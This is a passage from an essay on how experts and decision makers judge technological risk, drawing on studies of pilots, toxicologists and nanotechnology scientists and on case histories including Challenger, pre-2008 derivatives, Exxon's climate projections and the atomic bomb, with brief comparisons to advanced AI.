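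Thomson and colleagues tested a group with better feedback. They compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men from the same military academy and aviation school, so sex and education couldn't explain a difference, although the trainees were about ten years younger. After any accident, a committee investigates and sends a report to every unit, where the pilots discuss it, while trainees learn about accidents only from their instructors.

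The experienced pilots and the trainees each rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss or a bird strike, from 0 to 100. The correlation between a man's ratings and how often the incidents had occurred averaged 0.29 for the experienced pilots and −0.04 for the trainees. So experience helped, but 0.29 is low, partly because the pilots also gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill, which is a sensible way to rate risk.

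The experienced pilots rated five types of incident significantly lower than the trainees did. Three of these, electrical failure, lightning and bird strikes, had a recorded frequency of zero, so the study's measure counts the lower ratings as accurate. But the published percentages fit a record of only about 81 incidents. A real danger could easily be missing from so short a list, and experts who learn from the list would worry less about that danger because it hasn't happened yet.

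Pilots with more hours also chose the riskier course more often in five imagined situations, such as flying out of their way to collect casualties after a generator had failed. The correlation between flying hours and risk-taking was 0.42. Thomson and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains this, though more experienced pilots may be right that they can handle more risk.

### Failures that nobody has seen

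People learn little about the risk of rare disasters from experience. Suppose one engineer thinks a certain kind of plant has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000. A plant then runs for ten years without a disaster. If the first engineer is right, the chance of this was 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the second is right, it was 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. An onlooker who started out evenly split between them should now be only about 52% confident in the second.

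She would need about 250 plant-years without a disaster to favour the second engineer by ten to one. A hundred identical plants would provide that record in two and a half years, but a technology with only a few installations can't. Neither can one whose makers keep changing the design, as AI developers do, because the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

Wright and colleagues (2009) suggest that there may be no feedback at all on risk judgements about major hazards in the nuclear industry. They also cite mad cow disease in Britain in the early 1990s, when experts had to estimate how many people would catch the human form from infected beef. Nobody had observed such transmission before, and the experts predicted the later deaths poorly. Politicians selectively used the experts' predictions to reassure the public.

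Accident investigations can partly make up for missing feedback. Engineers can learn how a system fails from a single thorough report, even if they learn little about how often it fails. What they learn remains useful because the chance of a given failure, such as the loss of an aircraft's hydraulics, stays fairly constant. If a failure has never happened, there is no accident to investigate. Analysts can at least check that an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, but this is a weak test because consistent probabilities can still be wrong, just as a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long gives consistent but wrong measurements.

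### Well-known and poorly known hazards

Without feedback, an expert has no record to consult and may also fall back on whether she likes the technology, as the affect heuristic describes. Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, studied when this happens.

Sokolowska and Sleboda ran four studies, with hazards that ranged from investments to applications of stem cell research. Some of the hazards provoke strong feelings, whether personal or in the form of public controversy, and others don't. Participants judged either general or specific risks and benefits. A general question might be how dangerous stem cell research is, and a specific one how likely a treatment is to cause a tumour. The studies also distinguished what lay people don't know but scientists do from what scientists don't know either, which earlier research had combined.

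Feelings about a hazard guided people's general judgements of its risks and benefits but not their specific ones. People tended to judge a hazard as less risky when they judged it more beneficial. Technical expertise helped people avoid this tendency, but only where scientists understood the consequences well. Experts also showed it when judging new and poorly understood hazards, such as stem cell research.

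Financial analysts show a similar split. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic et al., 2007) describes a study by Yoav Ganzach in which analysts judged stocks. When they didn't know a stock but thought it was good, they judged it to be both high in return and low in risk. When they knew the stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, which is how markets are supposed to work. Because the same profession showed both patterns, the difference can't come from comparing two kinds of people.

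These results weaken the claim that understanding a technology's power brings understanding of its risks. Someone may know exactly how to make a stem cell grow into heart tissue while nobody knows what that tissue will do in a patient after 20 years. A demonstration can often reveal a new technology's power long before its slower harms can appear. Loss of control over advanced AI, which no one has yet observed, looks much more like the stem cell case than like a familiar stock.

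Among experts, as among lay people, an inverse relation between perceived risks and benefits isn't proof of bias. But when the evidence is thin, an expert's confidence that a technology's benefits are large and its risks small should carry less weight than the same confidence about a well-studied one, such as seat belts.

### Toxicologists

Toxicologists are a good test of whether professionals keep their feelings from influencing their judgement of risk, because their field has a clear rule that the dose matters. *Intuitive toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public, and found that the public's judgements depended much less on dose. Lay people tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and to think that even slight exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to cause harm. A later Canadian survey found the same.

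Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) surveyed British toxicologists for *Evaluating Chemical Risks*. Of the 312 who replied, about 91% rejected the idea that someone exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer. Yet 27.5% agreed that they wouldn't drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at a level too low to concern regulators.

In a further study described by Slovic et al., British toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to worry a regulator. For 95 of the 97 toxicologists, the worse they had rated an item, the riskier they judged the exposure, with a median correlation of −0.50. The first ratings should hardly have mattered, because the risks at such doses should all be tiny.

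The toxicologists may have had a scientific reason for their ratings. Only about a third of those in the earlier British survey believed that carcinogens which damage genes have a safe threshold, so most may have thought that even a trace of some chemicals carries some risk. But the question set each exposure in proportion to the level that would worry a regulator for that chemical, which should already have allowed for much of the difference in how poisonous the chemicals are. The toxicologists whose ratings followed their feelings most closely in this task also tended to show the strongest inverse relation between risk and benefit in another, so some seem to rely on feeling more than others despite similar training.

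Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists are also open to this kind of influence. In a study that Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, 41% of these clinicians would refuse to discharge a patient when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence. Only 21% would refuse when told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The risk is the same in both cases, but the first wording makes clinicians picture violent people.

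### Two surveys on nanotechnology

In 2007, two teams published studies that compared experts and lay people on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Their results look contradictory.

In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (2007), Siegrist, Keller and colleagues gave 375 lay people and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards. Both groups thought asbestos was much riskier than the uses of nanotechnology, but lay people saw more risk than experts did.

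Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 of the most cited nanotechnology scientists and engineers. Of seven possible drawbacks, the public worried more about loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots, while the scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems.

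The samples differed, since Siegrist's experts were a small convenience sample in Switzerland, but the difference in the questions probably matters more. Siegrist and colleagues asked about applications, while Scheufele and colleagues asked about kinds of harm. Scientists could easily think a particular product is safer than the public does and still worry more than the public that nanoparticles in general might damage people's lungs.

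The American survey separates kinds of risk that a single rating would combine. The scientists worried less than lay people about terrorist use (a hostile-use risk) and an arms race (a racing risk). They worried more about pollution and illness, which are accident risks, but they didn't worry more about robots copying themselves out of control, which would also be an accident.

These same scientists were also more optimistic than the public about nanotechnology's benefits, including better medicine, a cleaner environment and stronger national defence. So the group that saw more promise in the technology also saw more of certain dangers, as our initial guess predicts. However, Scheufele and colleagues offer an explanation based on what each group had heard about the risks, which has little to do with promise. Scientists and regulators had been debating the lack of research on the toxicity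 of nanomaterials. In 2006 two British academies called for more research, and American campaigners lobbied the government over silver nanoparticles. The press gave these risks little attention and mostly covered nanotechnology favourably. The scientists may have worried about toxicity because colleagues had specifically warned them about it.

Knowing how to make nanoparticles didn't guarantee that a company assessed their risks. Siegrist told the trade site Nanowerk (2007) that a substantial number of companies had no structured way to do so.

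### Enthusiasm or knowledge

When experts see less risk than the public, one explanation is that people who already see less risk are more likely to become experts. People who dislike chemicals, for example, are unlikely to spend their careers making them. A research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that Americans who said they were familiar with nanotechnology viewed it more favourably and also tended to hold individualistic and hierarchical values. Those values may have both drawn them to the subject and made them like it. If so, teaching other people about nanotechnology wouldn't make them like it as much as this group does.

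Experts also differ from one another in ways that can't be explained simply by one group knowing toxicology and the other not. British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities, and women rated 27 of 29 hazards riskier than their male colleagues did. Industrial toxicologists may have chosen industry because they already liked chemicals, or come to like them because of who pays them. They may also have learned something at work about how companies handle chemicals.

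Experts may see less risk because there is less risk. Toxicologists are surely right that a trace of a carcinogen probably won't give someone cancer, and it would be wrong to treat their lack of alarm as a sign of bias. The pilot comparison also supports this explanation. Experienced pilots rated some incidents as less risky than trainees did, and a taste for flying can't easily explain the difference because both groups had chosen the same career. The difference could still arise if nervous pilots leave later, but the experienced group's ratings also fitted the record better.

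Whether an expert's calm about a technology reflects better judgment depends on which belief produces it. In Siegrist and colleagues' survey, experts' confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of how risky they thought nanotechnology was. A chemist may understand a particle thoroughly and have no special insight into whether an inspector will do her job. Su, Cacciatore and colleagues (2016) found in *Attitudinal gaps* that the public was more likely than experts to support regulating academic nanotechnology. The experts had knowledge the public lacked, but many also had laboratories that the rules would cover.

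Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying students before they choose a field and again ten years later, including those who have left the field. If future nanotechnologists already thought the technology safer than other students did at 18, selection would explain that part of the gap. If their worry fell only later, they may have learned more or come to depend on the field. Where researchers can count the harm, they could then check whose estimates had become more accurate.

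## How closeness to the technical work affects confidence in it

Few decision makers have built the technologies they decide about. A defence minister knows what a missile is for and how close to its target it should land, but she gets that figure from other people and has rarely seen the tests behind it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared how much people at different distances from the technical work trusted such figures. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) returns to the pattern he found.

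### The certainty trough

The engineers who produced the figures had plenty of doubts about them, as did people who felt alienated from the missile programme or favoured a rival weapon. The people with the fewest doubts were committed to the missiles and used the figures, but hadn't produced them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, the line starts high, dips for this middle group, and rises again. This dip in uncertainty is called the certainty trough.

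Engineers doubt a figure because they know the assumptions behind it, which a committed user doesn't see. For example, the United States tested its long-range missiles over the Pacific but would have fired most of them over the Arctic in a war, so estimates of their wartime accuracy depended on assumptions as well as tests.

Opponents distrust the people who supply the figure, though they may know no more than the user does. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, had long been sceptical of missiles and made their accuracy a campaign issue. MacKenzie, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, describes how people used doubts about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, for larger warheads and for cancelling the MX missile. An opponent's doubt is therefore weaker evidence of a real problem than an engineer's, because engineers usually want the system to work.

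The trough describes confidence that a technology works, which is different from confidence that it is safe. The two overlap for accident risk, because a system that doesn't work as designed can do harm. A minister who backs a programme is probably near the bottom of the trough. If so, she will underestimate the probability of failure, p in the earlier formula, however well she understands how bad a failure would be.

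Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on general circulation models, the computer simulations used to project climate change. She observed climate modellers at work, and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they deal with. She found it hard to separate a model's producers from its users, because people in several places contribute to it. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings.

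Lahsen's finding challenges the left side of MacKenzie's graph, where the producers are supposed to be the best judges. People who build something learn its weaknesses, but they can also become attached to it. Still, the finding gives little reason to trust ministers' judgment, because the users in her study included atmospheric scientists, who could check a model against their own knowledge of the atmosphere, which ministers lack.

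### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets and hot gas escaped. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose about one.

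The engineers' figure was consistent with the past failure rates of rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

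NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman wondered why, if they relied on engineering judgment, their figure was so far from the judgment of their own engineers.

The shuttle's later record fits the engineers' figure much better. It flew 110 more missions before it retired in 2011, and one of them, Columbia in 2003, ended in disaster. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least one loss in 110 flights would have been about 67%, compared with about 0.1% if the risk had been 1 in 100,000. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the later flights should have been somewhat safer than those the engineers were assessing.

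This looks like the certainty trough, with the managers as committed users, though the estimates for the shuttle's main engines fit the pattern less well. Those engines burned liquid fuel and worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
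| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were closest to the engine but thought it about 33 times safer than Marshall's engineers did. Feynman spoke to them only informally, so their figure may be rough. It still suggests, as Lahsen's study does, that makers can be too sure of their own work. Feynman's own estimate was nearer to Marshall's. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though only three failures came in the second half. He guessed there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission lasts about 500 seconds, the chance of a surprise was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that hadn't been fixed.

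NASA managers understood the shuttle's power and knew that an accident could kill a crew. They also knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack.

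Feynman offered two explanations for management's odds. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have believed their figure, which would mean "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had opposed launching in such cold weather.

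### Derivatives before 2008

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or the chance that a borrower will default. An airline might use one to protect itself against higher fuel prices, and a speculator might use the same contract to bet on the price. Banks trade many derivatives "over the counter", meaning directly with each other and with customers, not on an exchange.

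In his speech *Financial derivatives*, Alan Greenspan (1999), then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called the expansion of derivatives "by far the most significant event in finance" of the decade. He credited them with moving risk to the investors most able to bear it. He also explained very well how banks could misjudge that risk. Banks estimated their possible losses from past price movements. Greenspan warned that if the data left out panics, banks would underestimate the chance of extreme losses. They would also overestimate how much diversification protected them, because frightened investors sell everything at once.

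A bank might hold two investments, each with a 10% chance of a heavy loss. If the losses are independent, the chance of both happening is 1%. If only a panic can cause them, and a panic always causes both, the chance is 10%. A bank that assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the risk of losing heavily on both by a factor of ten.

Greenspan saw the danger in banks' risk models and wanted banks to test them against imagined panics. But he thought it would be "a major mistake" to abandon the models and return to regulators' own, simpler measures of risk. He made the serious argument that banks would then shift their money into whatever assets the regulators had rated as safer than they were.

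Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), saw much the same danger but wanted a different response. On 7 May 1998 her agency published a paper on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more regulation. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts that on the same day Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission declared their "grave concerns" about the paper. They feared it would cast doubt on the legal standing of existing contracts.

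That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the New York Fed persuaded 14 financial firms to rescue it with about $3.6 billion. The fund had built up derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion without its trading partners or regulators knowing. In testimony published by the CFTC (1998), Born called the episode a "wakeup call". Within weeks, Congress nevertheless blocked her agency from acting, and in December 2000, after she had left, it removed almost all oversight of these contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan on Risks, Regulation* reports that the day before Greenspan's 1999 speech, Born told the same conference that more regulation was needed to prevent a systemic collapse.

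In October 2008, at the height of the crisis, Greenspan told a House committee that the risk models had failed because their data covered only two decades, "a period of euphoria". He had described that weakness nine years earlier, but he was astonished that lenders had not protected their own shareholders. Naylor (2008) reported for American public radio that Greenspan conceded he might have been "partially" wrong not to regulate some derivatives, and that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. His knowledge of derivatives had served him fairly well, but he had misjudged how bankers would behave.

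Many bank executives knew less than he did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, reported in 2011 that senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms and risks of $79 billion of derivatives tied to mortgages. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a $40 billion holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The Commission also describes how mathematical models let managers "say, and maybe even believe" that they could control the risk of ever more complex products. These managers were in much the same position as MacKenzie's committed users. Emanuel Derman, who had worked on such mathematics at Goldman Sachs, was more doubtful, though he was speaking after the crash. He told the Commission that rockets obey gravity whatever people feel about it, and that markets don't work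 like that.

The Commission is not a neutral judge of the dispute between Born and Greenspan, because Born was one of its ten members. Born (2013) cites its report as evidence that decades of deregulation had made the financial system fragile. All four Republican appointees dissented from the report. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that most of the losses came from borrowing and mortgage investments that did not involve derivatives, with AIG the only significant exception. If so, Greenspan was less wrong about derivatives than his critics think. But that would not justify his trust in bankers, who were also supposed to control their borrowing and mortgage investments.

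### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's managers had better information. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, written between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 global temperature projections. The scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

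Supran and colleagues compared ExxonMobil's global warming projections with the warming that followed. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were statistically consistent with the observed warming. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means a perfect match and 0% means no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. A projection of 0.25°C of warming per decade would score about 75% if the world actually warmed by 0.20°C per decade. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and the outside scientists' averaged 69%.

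Exxon's scientists shared this knowledge with management. In July 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on the warming effect of carbon dioxide. A 1982 briefing that reached many managers included a projection that implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. Yet in 2015 Rex Tillerson, by then the chief executive, said that "we do not really know" how the effects of those two levels would differ. His predecessor, Lee Raymond, had called climate projections "sheer speculation" in 1999. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that Exxon emphasize scientific uncertainty in public.

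Exxon's managers understood the power of oil, and their scientists had told them about the risk of warming, which was an accident risk because nobody intended it. The documents can't show what each executive privately believed. Raymond and Tillerson were not yet running the company at the time of the early briefings, and they may have doubted their own scientists. Supran and Oreskes have also taken a side in the dispute by supporting campaigns against fossil fuel companies and giving expert help in lawsuits. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it misled people, but the comparison between projections and measured temperatures doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

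An Exxon executive could accept every figure in the 1982 briefing and still see little reason to sell less oil, because Exxon would profit immediately, while most of the harm from burning the oil would fall on other people decades later. The simple model of judged harm, however, implies that the projections should have worried Exxon's executives.

### Unknown, unheard or discounted

Decision makers failed in these cases in three different ways, which are easy to confuse afterwards.

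Sometimes nobody knew the risk. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created. Each trader knew his own contracts, but no one could see how a failure would spread. Banks had concentrated their risks, though officials thought they had spread them widely. No briefing could have helped, because nobody had yet collected the information to put in one.

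In other cases, people lower in the organization understood the risks but the people making the decisions did not. Organizations can arrange for that understanding to reach decision-makers. Feynman found a good example at NASA, where a separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and any error found at that stage was treated as very serious. He thought this system was excellent, although NASA had let its standards slip for the boosters and engines. But managers had begun to suggest cutting back the software tests as an unnecessary expense.

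In other cases, the decision makers heard the warning and gave it too little weight. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognized as early as September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", but they kept lending. NASA's officials responded similarly to the eroded O-rings, and Exxon's managers seem to have done the same with the climate projections. Another briefing would probably have achieved little. Greenspan also gave a warning too little weight, but he gave reasons for his choice that an informed person could accept, and he would have passed the test of understanding proposed earlier.

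People's own accounts are poor evidence of whether they failed to see a risk or saw it and failed to act. Rubin told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had personally agreed with Born about derivatives, but that opposition from the financial industry had been insurmountable. If that is true, he knew the risk and gave way to pressure. But in 1998 he had put his name to a statement against her. An executive facing a lawsuit has the opposite incentive, because it is usually safer to admit ignorance than to admit ignoring a warning. Dated documents, like the Exxon briefings, are much better evidence, though they show only what someone was told.

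## Nuclear weapons and reactors: which dangers were foreseen, and by whom

The scientists who built the atomic bomb, and the politicians they answered to, left many dated documents. By the summer of 1945, almost everyone who knew of the project believed the bomb would be enormously powerful, but they disagreed about what to fear from it.

### Szilard and the German bomb

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read in a London newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard recalls in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he thought of a chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the number of atoms split would double at each step. After 67 doublings, that number would exceed 10²⁰.

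Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He already knew of the danger from the novel, so he understood what a chain reaction might mean when he thought of it. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

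Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, studied Szilard's efforts. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". The physicists who ignored Szilard before December 1938 had good reasons. Fission, the splitting of uranium, was not discovered until that month, and in 1934 nobody knew of a reaction that released more neutrons than it absorbed.

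After the discovery, Szilard urged other physicists not to publish results that might help Germany. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) describes Szilard's argument with Enrico Fermi, who later led the work on the first reactor. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the unproven possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Both men understood the physics, so more knowledge of it wouldn't have settled their disagreement. Ord adds that people used "conservative" in the same two ways at a 2015 AI safety conference, where AI researchers assumed slow progress and safety experts assumed fast progress.

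MIRI's *New report*, which summarizes Grace's findings, judges that Szilard's secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to join the campaign, and his published measurements led several governments to start weapons programmes.

Szilard also drafted the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed and Alexander Sachs, a friend of President Franklin Roosevelt, took to the White House in 1939. The risk of hostile use needed very little explaining because the feared user was Hitler. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt replied to Sachs, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up."

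But the letter produced only a slow committee with $6,000 to spend on research. The American programme grew quickly after a British report in 1941 concluded that a bomb was practical. By then, fear that Germany would build one first had drawn many scientists into a race. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb before the war ended, and Ord thinks some of the scientists might have stopped work if they had known.

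### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and then visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that he immediately began to worry about the arms race that would follow once the Soviet Union had the bomb too. He wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviets about the project before using the bomb, so that all three might agree on how to control it.

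Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, rejected the idea. Bohr still wrote to him about the competition between nations that the weapon could bring (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). Roosevelt was friendlier and let Bohr think he agreed. But in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and, in a secret note, rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an international agreement (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project. The note also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

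Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Roosevelt's initials on the note make this doubtful. Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that three days after initialing it, the president professed not to know what Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had passed on Bohr's ideas, was so worried about. Bush told his deputy James Conant in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt seemed to have "thought the matter only part way through".

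Very few people knew what Roosevelt and Churchill had decided. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park note, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

### Three officials who believed in the bomb

Roosevelt had told his successor, Harry Truman, almost nothing about the atomic bomb project. Within two weeks of Truman taking office, two of his officials had written memoranda in which they agreed about the bomb's power but disagreed about its dangers.

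General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected each bomb to equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and thought later ones might reach 100,000. He concluded in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the United States' future would be "much safer" if it kept its lead.

Two days later, with Groves's report in hand, Stimson (1945) told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that the American monopoly wouldn't last. Scientists would find cheaper methods, and small nations or even groups might then build a bomb in secret and use it to defeat a much larger country within days. He thought the bomb might destroy civilization and that controlling it would require inspections inside countries on a scale nobody had contemplated. In September, he called the bomb "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into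 the old concepts" in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* and urged Truman to think hard about how to approach the Russians.

Stimson did not conclude that America should refrain from using the bomb in the war, and in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) he recalled that no responsible official had ever suggested this to him.

In May 1945, Szilard and two colleagues went to South Carolina to see James Byrnes, who became Truman's Secretary of State that July. As Szilard told it, he warned Byrnes of an arms race, saying that using the bomb on Japan might soon make Russia an atomic power. Byrnes answered that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. He also said that Congress would want to see results for the two billion dollars it had spent, and that a display of American might could make Russia "more manageable" in eastern Europe. Szilard was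 "completely flabbergasted" by this last idea.

Szilard taped these recollections around 1960, when he had no reason to flatter Byrnes. But the conversation is plausible, since Byrnes is well known to have hoped the bomb would help him in negotiations. The more powerful he thought it was, the more he could expect to gain from having it, provided nobody else got one soon.

So the main disagreement was about how soon the Soviet Union could catch up. That month, Byrnes had heard Bush and Conant's estimate of three or four years and Groves's estimate of about 20. If someone had persuaded him that Groves was wrong about Russian geology and industry, he could have changed his mind about the arms race without changing his view of the bomb.

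### The Franck Report

In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, considered each way America might hope to stay ahead in nuclear weapons (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy would fail because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts since 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because Russia covered a fifth of the Earth's land and was very unlikely to lack large deposits. A bigger stockpile wouldn't make America safe either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. The scientists expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

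Scientists in Chicago proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before the United States decided whether to use it on Japan. But the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee's scientific panel then considered the proposal. Its four members, who included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, knew at least as much about the bomb as anyone in Chicago. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that they disagreed with the proposal because they thought no demonstration would make Japan surrender.

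The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Franck and colleagues had predicted the date very well, though partly by luck. Ord reports that spies are often thought to have saved the Soviets one or two years, so without them the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still much closer to the scientists' estimate than to Groves's. American intelligence agencies had expected the test later. Houghton, in a dissertation on atomic intelligence, asks why their effort against the Soviet Union failed so completely after their success against Germany.

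The warning about a first strike has been less accurate. No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Franck and colleagues mostly discounted retaliation because they thought a surprise attack would cripple the victim. They did not foresee that the United States and the Soviet Union would hide missiles in submarines, which a first strike can't reliably destroy.

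### The Baruch Plan

The American government tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. In January 1946 James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, appointed a committee on international control, so he had not dismissed the idea. The committee's report, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous nuclear plants.

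Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and objected to losing its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

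Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin already had a bomb programme and may not have accepted inspectors on any terms. But the episode shows how racing risk differs from the other kinds, because both governments could foresee the race and each still preferred it to the other's terms for avoiding it.

Even Szilard gave in to this logic. Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard* that after the Soviet test, Szilard warned of a race for the hydrogen bomb and argued that America should start work on the weapon.

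### Why the scientists had little influence

Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) blames Szilard's failures largely on his approach to politics. In physics, he had won respect by taking good ideas directly to famous people. But Washington was full of people with ideas who wanted money, and Bush and Conant protected themselves by ignoring anything that came outside official channels. When a scientist in England urged Conant in 1941 to speed up work on fission, Conant "quickly terminated the conversation and forgot the incident". The scientist was trying to tell him about the bomb's power, so officials could ignore news of power as readily as news of danger.

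Byrnes's account of Szilard's visit fits this explanation. He wrote that Szilard's manner and wish to help make policy had made a bad impression on him. In July Szilard organized a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused detailed public terms of surrender. Seventy people signed it, but it probably never reached Truman.

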